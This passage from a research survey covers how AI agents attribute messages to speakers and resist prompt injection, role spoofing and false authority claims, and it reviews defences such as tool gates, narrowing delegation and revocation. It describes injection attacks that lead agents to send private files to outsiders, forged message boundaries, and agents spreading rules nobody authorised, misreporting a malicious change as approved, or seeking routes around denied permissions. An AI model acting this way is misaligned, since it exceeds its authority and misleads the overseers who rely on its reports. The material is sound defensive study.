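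The case resembles a role handoff, though it is borderline for the same reason as the forged minutes. Negev's request to enforce the bans relied on a document that appeared to represent the whole server, and Negev controlled both the request and the document. Ash then shared the link to this constitution with another agent, Jarvis, and explained what it meant, although nobody had told Ash to spread it. To Jarvis, the rules now came with a fellow agent's recommendation, but this added no independent evidence that anyone entitled to make rules had approved them.

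If Ash had saved a copy of the agreed text, with a note of who wrote it, Negev's later edits would have had no effect until Ash accepted a new version. The copy would also have preserved any bad rule in the original, so Ash still needed Chris's approval before adopting rules about whom to remove from his server.

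## Whether models keep track of who is speaking

To follow the building firm's rule about who may approve a change of bank details, an agent in a shared channel has to attribute each message to a speaker, recall what that speaker may authorise, and apply those limits when instructions conflict. It has to keep doing so as the conversation grows. It can succeed at some of these tasks and fail at others. For instance, it may correctly attribute a message to the purchasing colleague but fail to recall that purchasing can't approve the change.

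### Text that sounds like a role

Most research on attribution concerns role tags rather than people. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that a tag often doesn't determine how a model represents the text inside it. In *role confusion*, a model treats text as coming from the source it sounds like, regardless of its tag.

They measured this with *role probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal state. As the model processes a token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, *h*. A probe converts *h* into a probability for each role *r*:

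P(*r* | *h*) = exp(*w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ) / Σₛ exp(*w*ₛ · *h* + *b*ₛ),

where the sum runs over all the roles and the weights *w* and *b* come from training the probe.

Ye and colleagues trained the probe on 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model, wrapping every passage in each of five tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Because the words were identical under all five tags, the probe could learn only how the tag itself changed the model's internal state. In ordinary conversations, text tagged as the user's usually looks like questions and text tagged as reasoning looks like analysis, so a probe trained on them could learn the style and ignore the tag.

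They then applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags, the probes identified the model's reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85 per cent. Without tags, the probability was 83 per cent. When the researchers put the entire conversation inside user tags, it was again 85 per cent, and the probes assigned an average probability of only 2 per cent to the same passages being the user's.

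The probe could not have learned the style of reasoning text. If text in that style activates the probe anyway, the text must put the model into much the same internal state as the reasoning tag does. This is plausibly because the tag and the style nearly always occur together in the model's own training, so the model never had to represent them separately. When the two conflict, the style has the stronger effect.

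The 85 per cent figure comes from one conversation with one model, but a test of 200 conversations with four open models gave similar results. After the researchers tagged text in a user's style as tool output, it still registered as the user's at 76 to 88 per cent. An agent faces the same mismatch when a web page contains a command written in its user's style.

Ye and colleagues devised an attack that puts text imitating a model's reasoning into a user's message or a tool's output. Its success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent when they kept the argument but rewrote it in ordinary prose.

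They also tested a more standard prompt injection 1,000 times on gpt-oss-20b. In each trial, the agent had to summarise a web page containing the same hidden command to send a private file to an outsider. Only the text around the command varied, across 212 versions. The researchers measured how strongly the command registered in the model as the user's and grouped the trials by that measure. The attack succeeded in 2 per cent of trials in the lowest group and 70 per cent in the highest.

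Part of that difference could arise because some versions make a command look more legitimate, so Ye and colleagues compared versions that claimed the same role. In their statistical model, a 10-point rise in how strongly the command registered as the user's multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8 (e^0.6). Role confusion therefore predicts success well, but this doesn't prove that it caused the whole difference.

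### Forged message boundaries

Newer models have the same weakness in a somewhat different form. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model could identify roles perfectly by looking back to the latest special token, which outsiders can't produce, and reading the role name after it. Even a two-layer network can do this. But in ordinary training data, judging by style or by anything resembling a message boundary also gives the right answer almost every time, so training does little to favor the reliable method.

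The researchers placed text in tool outputs that imitated the wording and formatting of a user's message. A model might refuse a request because it is harmful, regardless of who sent it, so they also measured how often the model complied when the real user made the request.

| Model | Complied with the real user | Complied with the imitation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
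| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

The imitation worked about as well as the real thing on every model except Claude Sonnet 5. In another test, which used routine tasks such as forwarding an email, it succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5 per cent. The attacker could insert any characters, but many real tools would filter some of them out, so these figures measure the vulnerability of the models more than that of finished products.

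To find out which cues the models used, Edelman and colleagues asked them whether a message was a tool result. Some conversations had misleading content but no forged boundaries, while others had forged boundaries around random web text that gave no hint of a speaker. Forged boundaries fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 erred more often on misleading content. Style therefore explains only part of the confusion, and how much varies by model.

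Training the model to resist one cue did little to help it resist the other. Before this training, both kinds of imitation completely fooled Qwen3.5-27B. After training on misleading content, it handled new examples of that kind well, but its accuracy on forged boundaries reached at most 36.2 per cent and didn't improve at all for the format its own developer uses. Training on forged boundaries gave no protection against misleading content. A laboratory that trains its model against known attacks may report large gains while the model remains vulnerable to variations.

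### From system roles to named people

All these experiments concern roles that the system defines. In a staff channel, the finance director and the purchasing colleague usually share the user tag, and no one appears to have trained role probes on named people. It is therefore an inference that a model would attribute a message to the finance director because it sounds like the director, whatever name appears beside it.

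Names may work worse than tags. Developers train models heavily on a handful of tags, which have dedicated tokens, whereas a colleague's name is ordinary text that may not have appeared in the model's training data. But a finance director's emails are much less distinctive than a model's private reasoning, so their style may confuse the model less. Researchers could test this by putting the same approval under the director's name and a trainee's, in each person's usual style and then in the other's.

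Speech models, an indirect comparison, have the speaker's voice as well as the words. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026) reports that they still fail at basic attribution and ignore the voice when they can rely on the meaning of the words. *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) reports that general-purpose memory systems also attribute statements to the wrong person in long group conversations. Chen and colleagues reviewed assistants that involve other people and found that researchers had tested ways of representing speakers and their roles, but not whether these reduce the attribution errors seen when an assistant records several people's requests.

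### Named people with different permissions

Muses-Bench, which Yang and colleagues built from their multi-user scenarios, tests the later steps with named people. It covers 26 models in three situations. In the first, people of different rank send requests, and the model has to choose which ones to accept and then carry those out. In the second, the model controls access to a restricted resource and has a list of who may see it. In the third, the model arranges a meeting and may have to ask people when they are free.

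These are the scores of some of the newer models, out of 100:

| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets | Serving authorised people | Arranging meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

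The score for choosing requests falls when a model accepts an invalid request or rejects a valid one. The scores in the first two columns are high, so these models can usually work out which of several named people should prevail. Conflict still makes the work harder. GPT-5.6 Sol satisfied 94.2 per cent of the requirements when everyone's requests were compatible, but 86.8 per cent when they clashed.

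Readers need to consider the middle columns together. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never disclosed anything to the wrong person, but it also failed to serve about 40 per cent of the people on the list. An accounts agent that behaved this way would frustrate both the fraudster and the real finance director. GLM-5.3 did well on both measures, so a model doesn't have to sacrifice one for the other.

Yang and colleagues tested their three ways of attaching names under four conditions: no attack, false claims of authorisation, pressure, and role-playing. Differences between models mattered much more than the labelling or the type of attack. This is mildly encouraging about false claims, but the test made them fairly easy to reject. The harness labelled every speaker correctly, and the model's instructions listed the people who were really authorised, so an intruder's claim contradicted the list. Checking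 the list would not expose a fraudster who posts under an authorised person's name.

Secrets also became less safe as the conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 5 kept them 99.7 per cent of the time in the first round and 91.1 per cent in the tenth. If each round had independently carried the same risk as the first, the figure after ten rounds would have been about 97 per cent (0.997¹⁰), so leaks must have been more likely in the later rounds. In one conversation, the much older Claude 3.5 Haiku refused an unauthorised request, then revealed the protected value after the user gave a pretext, while still stating that direct access was forbidden. It still applied the rule to the database itself, but not to the data inside.

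### The effect of other people in the conversation

A role handoff depends on extra speakers, whose presence alone can make a model easier or harder to mislead. Yang and colleagues reran the access tests on four models with only one person talking to the assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for keeping secrets fell by 20.2 points over the conversation when others were present and by 6.6 when the attacker was alone. GPT-5.2 leaked nothing when others were present, but leaked in about 32 per cent of conversations with a lone attacker.

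Yang and colleagues suggest that the legitimate users kept reminding GPT-5.2 of the policy. In a role handoff, the other apparent parties would be working for the fraudster, and this experiment didn't include accomplices who vouched for one another. It does show that a model's resistance to a single impostor doesn't reliably predict its resistance in a group, which can be higher or lower.

Models also have trouble keeping people separate when nobody is lying. One version of the meeting task replaced all the participants with a single organiser who answered from their calendars. The constraints were the same, but success rose by 15 to 32 points in all four models. Evidently, part of the difficulty is following several people, in addition to finding a free hour.

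In another version, the instructions based authority on responsibility for the task and usually gave the highest level to someone with a junior title. Three of the four models did about as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points, which suggests that it partly went by seniority even though the instructions told it not to. At the building firm, that habit could lead a model to accept new bank details from a fraudster posing as the chief executive, even though the chief executive can't approve such changes.

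### A conflict worked by hand

Muses-Bench usually ranks people by a single level of authority. Zhang and colleagues proposed attaching a privilege value to each instruction and tested the idea in a benchmark called ManyIH-Bench. The following example applies their method to the letting agency.

The agency's assistant is drafting a letter to the tenant about the deposit. The harness has attached a privilege number to each instruction, and 1 is the highest.

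| Privilege | Instruction |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the letter under 100 words |
| 2 | Give the deposit's full history, in at least 300 words |
| 3 | Mention only the latest payment |
| 4 | Sign it with the agency's name |

The assistant can start with the highest-privilege instruction and work down, accepting each one unless it conflicts with one already accepted. It accepts instruction 1 and rejects instruction 2, because a letter can't be both under 100 words and over 300. It accepts instruction 3, which conflicts only with the rejected instruction 2. It also accepts instruction 4, which has the lowest privilege but conflicts with nothing. The result is a short, signed letter about the latest payment.

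A model can go wrong here by obeying only the highest-ranked person, by following the latest message, or by ignoring the signature because someone junior asked for it. The rule itself can also be unclear. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, define the set *A* of instructions to follow, out of all the instructions *I*, as

*A* = *I* \ {*i* : some *j* in *I* outranks *i* and conflicts with it}.

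Taken literally, this formula also removes instruction 3 because it conflicts with the higher-ranked instruction 2, even though instruction 2 has itself been overridden. ManyIH-Bench tells models to follow as many instructions as possible, which favours keeping instruction 3. A developer who writes a ranking for a shared channel should decide in advance whether an overridden instruction can still override others.

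### Results with up to 12 levels

ManyIH-Bench has 853 tasks. In 427 of them, the model writes a short program while following conflicting style instructions, for example about names or quotation marks. The other 426 add conflicting instructions to those taken from 46 real agents. The tasks have up to 12 privilege levels, assigned at random, and contain no deception.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score, at 42.7 per cent. GPT-5.4 scored 39.4 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 33.2 per cent. Newer releases haven't clearly improved. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 60.9 per cent, compared with 53.9 for GPT-5.5, 52.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 50.4 for Claude Opus 5.

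These scores are lower than the rate at which models follow individual instructions, because a model passes a task only if it follows every instruction that should prevail. GPT-5.6 Sol met all six prevailing style instructions in 57.9 per cent of the programming tasks. If its errors were independent, it followed each instruction about 91 per cent of the time (0.913⁶ ≈ 0.579). Some failures on the agent tasks may also be due to errors in the benchmark's automatic checks, which a language model wrote. A human reviewer examined 100 of these checks and found 81 of them faithful to the instruction.

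Even so, a 9 per cent error rate is high for an agent that handles payments. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of levels from 6 to 12, adding conflicts but keeping the number of prevailing instructions at six, accuracy fell by 6.8 to 24.1 points, depending on the model. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 15.5 per cent with no reasoning to 60.9 per cent at the high reasoning setting.

The models were also sensitive to how the harness wrote the privileges. When it used scores, where the largest number wins, instead of ranks, where 1 is highest, GPT-5.4 did 8.4 points worse on the programming tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 did 8.0 points worse. In another test, the researchers shifted the scores by up to three without changing their order, so the correct answer stayed the same. The outcome still changed in 8 to 17 per cent of tasks for five of the six models. Some of those changes may be ordinary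 variation between runs, but a firm that renumbers its staff's privileges would be wise to test its agent again.

### Rules that recede into the past

A firm normally puts a rule about who may approve what at the start of the conversation, so each new message adds to the text between the rule and the latest request. Kariyappa and Suh studied this by adding harmless exchanges between a system instruction and a user's conflicting request. In their simplest example, the system message told Gemma 4 31B to answer only in English, and the user's final message asked for French. The model kept to English 61.7 per cent of the time after one intervening exchange, but never after eight.

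Gemma could still detect the conflict, though. When the researchers separately asked it whether the request conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, it answered correctly almost every time.

Kariyappa and Suh then read the reasoning of three models to find where they went wrong. A model can fail to identify the relevant instruction, identify it but resolve the conflict wrongly, or reach the right decision and then write something else. On rule-following tasks, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly resolved conflicts wrongly when the instructions were close together, and increasingly overlooked the system's instruction as the gap grew. On secret-protection tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often reasoned correctly and then gave a reply that broke the rule. These failures call for different training, and a single compliance score would not distinguish them. The diagnosis is approximate because a model's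 written reasoning may not reflect everything that shaped its answer.

The position of text can also affect whether it counts as a system instruction. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a properly tagged system message at the hundredth token. For gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the beginning registered as system text at close to 100 per cent, while the real system message registered at about 5 per cent.

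Some models give the opening text less weight. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, scored nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open models. A policy at the start of the system or developer message lost most conflicts with later lines in every Qwen model, but won most of them with gpt-oss when that model acted. A developer who moves an agent from one model to another could therefore change whose instruction prevails without changing the rules.

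### Training and input formats

Models need accurate information about the speakers, but they may still use it badly. The simplest way to provide it is to explain the ranking in the prompt. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites earlier studies in which this helped little and models responded more to social signs of authority than to the intended ranking. Yang and colleagues went further, giving four models a registry of each person's authenticated identity, role and authority, along with a procedure for settling conflicts. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points for Qwen3-30B and fell by 5.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the changes for GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini were within the margin of error.

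A model trained the way Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini has much less information to use when different sources share one block. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained with its three highest levels merged into a single system message. The model could not tell which passage came from which level, but it sometimes chose correctly because safety policies have recognisable wording. A model that reads Helen's and Piotr's messages under one user tag has the same problem, and may also favour whoever writes in the style of a policy.

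Other methods change how the model processes its input or chooses its words:

- *IHDec* (2026) adjusts how a model selects each token, without retraining it. In conversations of several turns with conflicting instructions, Llama 3.1 8B reached 50.68 per cent accuracy with this method, compared with 13.25 per cent when the prompt alone carried the rules and 12.60 with a method that marks the source of each piece of text.
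- *Heads of Security* (2026) adds learned controls to the part of the network that decides which earlier text to draw on. According to the probes of Ye and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b then recognised tool outputs as tool outputs much more strongly.
- The speech model in *HEAR Who Said What* first writes a transcript with a speaker's name beside each remark, and only then reasons about it. Its developers report better results on other tests with several speakers too.
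- *SpeakerMem-R1* stores people's exact words with a link to the source, and keeps separate summaries for each person and for the group.

The last two come closest to what a staff channel needs because they deal with individual people. However, *SpeakerMem-R1* assumes that the list of participants is reliable, and it still has difficulty with aliases and membership changes.

### Asking the model to check itself

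Because Gemma could spot conflicts that it failed to act on, Kariyappa and Suh had models check their own work. In one arrangement, a second copy of the model looks for a conflict in the input while the main copy answers. If the second copy finds one, the harness discards the answer, adds a warning and starts again. In the other, the model reviews its finished draft and rewrites it if the draft breaks a higher-priority instruction.

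Reviewing the draft cut failures to follow rules by 81 to 99 per cent across Gemma 4 31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. It also made the typical harmless request 48 per cent slower, compared with 17 per cent for the input check. The gains were smaller against an attacker who kept adapting. With GPT-5.3, the input check reduced successful attacks by 45 per cent and the draft review reduced them by 30 per cent. The input check had detected nearly all the attacks that still succeeded, so the models often complied with attacks after being warned.

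Edelman and colleagues instead compared the model's internal state with the harness's record of the tag it gave each message. If a role probe indicates that the model is treating part of a tool output as the user's words, the harness can raise an alarm. The probes, trained on whole conversations made of random tokens, separated clean inputs from successful imitations almost perfectly, with false alarms below 1 per cent. Asking the model who had sent a passage was less secure, because the attacker could include an instruction to answer falsely.

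Probes don't always work this well. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted the method of Ye and colleagues to detect injections in user messages, and obtained scores between 0.63 and 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Edelman and colleagues also got weaker results from probes trained in the earlier way, on single messages. Even a perfect role probe would detect only text that the model attributes to the wrong role.

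The same comparison could in principle protect people who share the user tag. If Piotr pasted a line that looked like Helen's into his own post, the harness would record the whole post as coming from Piotr's account, and a probe might show that the model was treating the line as Helen's. Someone would first have to train a probe that recognises individual speakers.

### When the label itself is false

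Both benchmarks assume the labels are true. Muses-Bench gives the model each person's real role, and ManyIH-Bench assumes a trusted party has set the privileges. Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker who could attach a high privilege to an instruction could exploit their format.

In the accounts fraud, suppose the harness takes the name "finance director" from a profile field that anyone can edit. An agent with perfect tracking would attribute the message to the finance director, recall that the director may approve new bank details, find no conflicting instruction and remember all this throughout the conversation. It would then pay the fraudster, because the label it had tracked was false.

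An agent with a worse memory might have been safer, since it could have forgotten the approval and asked again, but it could just as easily have forgotten that purchasing can't approve the change. Accurate tracking keeps the agent from mistaking the colleague's support for the director's permission, or a pasted line for a new speaker. It can't reveal that the director, the colleague and the supplier's employee are one person. The agent would record three speakers, as the fraudster intended, unless software outside the conversation had checked who controlled each account.

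## Checking authority outside the conversation

To stop a fraudster from using the finance director's name, the firm has to record which account belongs to the director and what that account may approve. The firm should keep this record in the harness or the payment software behind it, where messages can't change the record.

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) proposes a test for whether a system checks authority outside the conversation. The system passes only if the agent can't exceed the authority someone gave it, even when an attacker controls everything the model writes. If the model decides who has permission, the system fails, because an attacker only has to persuade the model. Assuming that the attacker has this much control suits role handoffs, since a model that has accepted a false approval makes the same request as one an attacker controls outright.

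Common tools for building agents leave authority checks to the developer. Dantuluri and Sundi ran a scripted agent in one framework, LangGraph, and inspected the code of two others, CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three checked authority by default. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, offered partial protection. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells authority checks, but the three frameworks are public, and an independent audit they cite reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph.

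### Delivering, authorising and carrying out

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, separate three relations that a chat window runs together: who can deliver a message to whom, who can authorise an action, and who can ask a tool to carry it out. In the accounts case they look like this:

| Party | Can message the agent | Can authorise new bank details | Can ask the payment software to change them |
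|---|---|---|---|
| Finance director | Yes | Yes | No |
| Purchasing colleague | Yes | No | No |
| Supplier's employee | Yes | No | No |
| Accounts agent | – | No | Yes |

A *tool gate*, which connects the last two columns, is a check in ordinary software that must pass before the system carries out an action the model requests. The agent can request the change, but the payment software makes it only if the request includes valid proof of approval.

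In the rule that Zhu and colleagues use, a proof *π* for an action *x* must pass three checks. The signatures must apply to this exact action on this exact record, the proof must be recent enough, and the signers must include a group that the firm's policy accepts:

Verifyₓ(*π*) = Bindₓ(*π*) ∧ Fresh(*π*) ∧ (∃ *Q* ∈ 𝒬ₓ : *Q* ⊆ *S*(*π*)).

Here ∧ means "and", 𝒬ₓ is the list of groups that may authorise *x*, and *S*(*π*) is the set of people whose signatures the software has authenticated, so two signatures from one person count once. The last part requires at least one group *Q* on the list whose members have all signed.

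The fraudster's first message has the director's name but no signature, so *S*(*π*) is empty and the check fails. The colleague's confirmation adds nothing to *S*(*π*). Even a real purchasing officer's signature wouldn't help, because purchasing belongs to no group on the list. The agent may be convinced after all four messages, but the check still fails. If the fraudster attaches a genuine approval that the director signed for another supplier, Bindₓ fails. An old approval for this supplier fails Fresh.

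### The authority cut

Zhu and colleagues define the *authority cut* as the smallest number of compromised signers who can produce a valid proof of a false claim:

*κ*(*x*) = min |*Q*|, taken over all *Q* in 𝒬ₓ.

If the finance director alone can approve the change, a fraudster needs only the director's signing credential to authorise it, along with anything else the director could approve. If the firm instead requires approval from any two of the director, the chief accountant and the company secretary, the fraudster needs two people's credentials. Adding more speakers to the chat doesn't change the number of credentials needed in either case.

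The two-of-three rule is much safer than the single-signer rule if the credentials are independent. If each credential has a probability *p* of 2 per cent of being stolen, the single-signer rule fails 2 per cent of the time, while the two-of-three rule fails with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, or about 0.12 per cent. The two-of-three rule can also be more convenient. If each person is reachable on 90 per cent of days, at least two of the three are reachable on about 97 per cent.

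But the cut depends on assumptions that an office can easily break. One is that nobody shares credentials. An assistant who knows both the director's and the accountant's passwords brings the cut back to one. Another is that honest signers never sign a false claim they have no evidence for. The purchasing officer the fraudster telephoned was honest and still confirmed a false number. A fraudster could use the same role handoff on the director and the accountant, telling each that the other has checked the number. The software would then receive two valid signatures even though neither signer had checked it. To prevent this, at least one signer has to call the supplier on a phone number from an old invoice.

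### What the models requested and what the gate allowed

Zhu and colleagues tested four models on 240 cases each. In every case, an action such as a reimbursement needed approval, but the claim of approval was false and the attached proof was invalid.

| Model | Requested the action | Action carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
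| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The zeros were guaranteed because the researchers programmed the gate to reject invalid proofs. The requests are more informative, since without the gate the four models would have carried out 257 unauthorised actions in total. After each refusal, the researchers gave the model an up-to-date record of the true state, and in all 257 cases it then chose a safe step.

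Signs of authority in the text were a poor substitute for the gate. In another experiment, Nemotron chose the protected action on 50 per cent of false claims, and on 83.3 per cent when the prompt included a block of metadata that conferred no authority. In an older set of tasks, an authenticated delegation made Claude Sonnet 5 choose the action 33 to 42 percentage points more often. The increase was about the same for true and false claims, so the credential did not make the model better at telling them apart.

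The gate couldn't tell them apart either. When enough compromised signers approved a false claim, Llama requested the action and the gate allowed it in every case, under both the one-signer and two-of-three rules. When fewer signers were compromised than the rule required, Llama didn't request the action and the gate didn't allow it. Only Llama passed the entry checks for this experiment, and those checks partly selected for models that behaved as expected. The result therefore confirms the mechanism but provides little evidence about models in general.

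A gate also has to cover every route to the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, notes that agents by design look for another path when denied permission. If the accounts agent can also run commands on the computer that holds the supplier database, it can bypass a gate on the payment tool.

### Account identifiers

The simplest improvement is for the harness to attach each sender's permanent account number to every message, in a field that users can't write to, and look the number up in the staff directory. The harness then finds that the "finance director" message came from an account that isn't the director's, and can reject the instruction before the model reads it. If the fraudster has only been changing a display name, the same number appears beside all three speakers, which shows that they share an account. If the fraudster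 has opened three accounts, the numbers differ and the harness can't link the speakers this way.

MPAC, the protocol for agents that work for different people, has a similar barrier. Every participant must register before the software accepts any other message from it. Qian and colleagues wrote 66 tests that try to get around the protocol's rules, but they leave it to whoever runs the system to issue identities. A careless administrator could still register one fraudster under three identities.

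Separate companies have no common staff directory. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes identifiers derived from a cryptographic key. The key's holder proves ownership by signing with it. A signature shows that the same key is in use as last time, but not that its holder works for the scaffolding firm. The paper's framework, which is mainly a formal model, also ties each agent to a responsible human for a limited period.

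An identifier shows only whose account sent the message. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, treats identification separately from delegation, which limits what the account may do.

### Delegation that only narrows

Suppose the finance director lets the accounts agent pay approved invoices of up to £25,000, to accounts already on file, until Friday. The agent hands the scaffolding invoice to a payment sub-agent, with permission to pay that invoice once, today. Each grant must stay within the limits of the one before it. If the fraudster persuades the sub-agent to use the new account number, the gate blocks the payment, however convincing the story was, because no grant in the chain covers new accounts.

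A record of who passed authority to whom is not enough, because existing standards can keep one without narrowing the permission at each step (*Bounded Agents*, 2026). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the result, in which a sub-agent acts with a valid credential but its action is no longer connected to what the user authorised. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes a limit, *K*, on how many times a recipient may pass authority on. If *K* = 0, the recipient can't pass it on at all, so a director's deputy couldn't appoint another deputy.

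Dantuluri and Sundi built a small broker that issues a new, narrower token at each step. It ties the token to the receiving agent, makes it expire quickly and checks it on every tool call. They tried 11 attacks on the design, such as removing a restriction or using a stolen token from another agent, and all failed. The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, though random forgeries have practically no chance against any sound signature. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad credential.

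The 1.5 reflects how small the simulated tasks were. The more useful result is that the number doesn't grow when the firm adds tools and records. When the researchers let an attacker present the victim's own identity, the stolen token worked. They haven't tested the broker with a live model, and a firm would still have to describe each task precisely enough for software to enforce. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* regards describing tasks this precisely as an unsolved problem, and describes narrowing itself as an intuition found in a few early papers.

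### Withdrawing authority

Suppose the fraudster does get into the director's account and approves the new number at nine o'clock. At ten the director notices and the firm cancels the credential. But the agent has already queued the payment for three o'clock, and the queue may never check the credential again.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, show why the usual signs of success can mislead here. The agent's process may have stopped, the task may report that it is cancelled and the token may be invalid, all while the payment is still on its way. Their procedure, applied to the firm, has four steps:

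1. The firm marks the director's old authority as retired, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it.
2. Every system that could still complete the payment, including the queue and the bank connection, starts refusing work that depends on the retired authority.
3. Software accounts for every item in transit between those systems.
4. Work that also has another valid approval continues, but only after the software has explicitly attached it to that approval.

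The procedure reports that everything has stopped, that something is still live, or that the status is unknown. If a system doesn't respond in time, the procedure reports that the status is unknown, never that everything has stopped. At the building firm, an unknown status would be a reason to telephone the bank before three o'clock.

All 17 outcomes in the test suite matched the design. Scheduled work still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only retired the authority. It did not go through in the four runs that did both, including one after a restart. The tests used no outside providers, and the procedure can't recover money that has already been sent.

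### Messages that carry proof

When one agent tells another that the director approved something, a signature on the message proves only which agent sent it. A deceived agent will sign the false statement too. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, proposes proof-carrying messages, in which each claim comes with records from a log that a separate signing service keeps and the sending agent can't write to. The receiver's software checks the records and marks the claim as proven, unproven or failed. It never marks a claim as proven if the claim rests only on the agent's own report.

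Suppose a purchasing agent tells the accounts agent that the director approved the new bank account number. The message must include three linked records: the decision that needed approval, the request sent to the director and the director's answer. All three are necessary because an agent names its own actions. It could call a harmless file-read "bank-change-approved", get the director to approve that, and present the answer as approval for the bank details. The approval must also match the request. In Ghosh's first test, a receiver that acted on the verdict alone would have accepted approval of a $5 refund as approval of a $50 one, so he added a check for this mismatch.

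The purchasing colleague's claim to have been in touch with the supplier would remain unverified, because the format covers only four kinds of event (a person's approval, a passed software test, a connection to a web host and a written file), and a telephone call isn't one of them. Mythos 5 told the next agent in a note that its malicious change had been approved, and under this format that claim would at best have counted as unproven.

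Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, 712 of them lies. It accepted ten of the lies, all of which cited real but outdated facts, such as a test that passed before the code changed. Models of six existing protocols each accepted between 504 and 712 of the lies. Ghosh built those models from the protocols' specifications and chose the kinds of lie himself, so the comparison may favor his design. Still, the gap has a convincing explanation, because most of the existing protocols authenticate the sender, which doesn't help when the sender is lying.

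Authority can go out of date as well. Ghosh's permissions last up to 24 hours, and nobody can revoke them. If the director appoints a deputy at nine and changes her mind at ten, the deputy's permission still works. *Provable Authority* (2026) has software look up the current authority in the organisation's own record each time, then issue a credential that works once. This catches the change at ten if somebody has updated the record.

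All these methods move trust from the agent to another system. An attacker who controls Ghosh's signing service can forge any approval, and one who can edit the staff directory can pose as the finance director.

### When the owner's account is in doubt

Doug and Mira, two of the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied, were right to refuse a researcher who posed as their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts. They had no reason to trust the email address the researcher wrote from.

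The two agents then checked the story by messaging Andy's Discord account, and received a reply saying it was still him. Both treated this as conclusive. But a thief in control of the account would have said the same, so the reply should have left them about as doubtful as before.

The agents also reassured each other. Mira had caught the trick too, and one agent called this "good redundancy". But both relied on the same Discord account, so their agreement added no evidence. Mira listed a real theft among the possible explanations but didn't pursue it.

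The researcher then offered a photograph and answers to personal questions. Doug replied, "You're offering authentication methods you control." The objection is good, for the same reason that a model shouldn't accept a test it has set itself. But the agents would accept only proof sent from an account the thief would hold, so a real Andy, writing from an address they didn't know, couldn't have satisfied them.

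The agents could, for example, have paused deletions, payments and ownership changes requested by either party and carried on with ordinary work. This wouldn't have required them to decide who was telling the truth. The pause would have to be short, because anyone could trigger it with an email.

### How a locked-out owner could get back in

A real Andy would need a way to prove his identity that he had set up before the theft and that didn't depend on the stolen accounts. *Account Recovery* (Saxe, 2023) lists the usual choices, including notifications, identity checks, security questions and a trusted intermediary. Some services offer no recovery at all. An article from IDPro, an association of digital-identity professionals, gives Reddit as an example of a middle ground. It accepts a backup code, but a user who has lost the code, the password and the other login devices loses the account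 permanently.

Andy may already have had another way to recover access to the agents, because he controlled their virtual machines through a web dashboard with a separate login. If the thief hadn't taken that login too, Andy could have stopped the machines and replaced his old Discord ID in the agents' instructions. Doug and Mira could have told the sender to use the dashboard, which would have helped the real Andy but not an impostor without the login.

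At the building firm, people should decide whether to restore someone's access, and the harness should handle the recovery. A locked-out finance director could go in person to the company secretary and the IT manager. If both recognised her, they would freeze the old account, cancel its sessions and pending approvals, and connect a new login to her role. The harness would notify every contact address on file and wait a day before letting the new login approve payments, so that the real director could object if an impostor had requested the recovery.

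Guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, prescribe how to plan for and respond to the loss or theft of a login device. *Delegation Rights* (2026) lists account recovery and irreversible transfers among the actions for which an agent should need separate confirmation.

Account recovery can also undo the two-of-three rule. If one help-desk worker can reset any signer's login, a fraudster can obtain two signatures by deceiving only that worker. The attackers who took over Instagram accounts used a recovery tool and didn't need the passwords. Resetting a signer's login should therefore require at least as many people as approving a payment.

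### Delay, refusals and tired approvers

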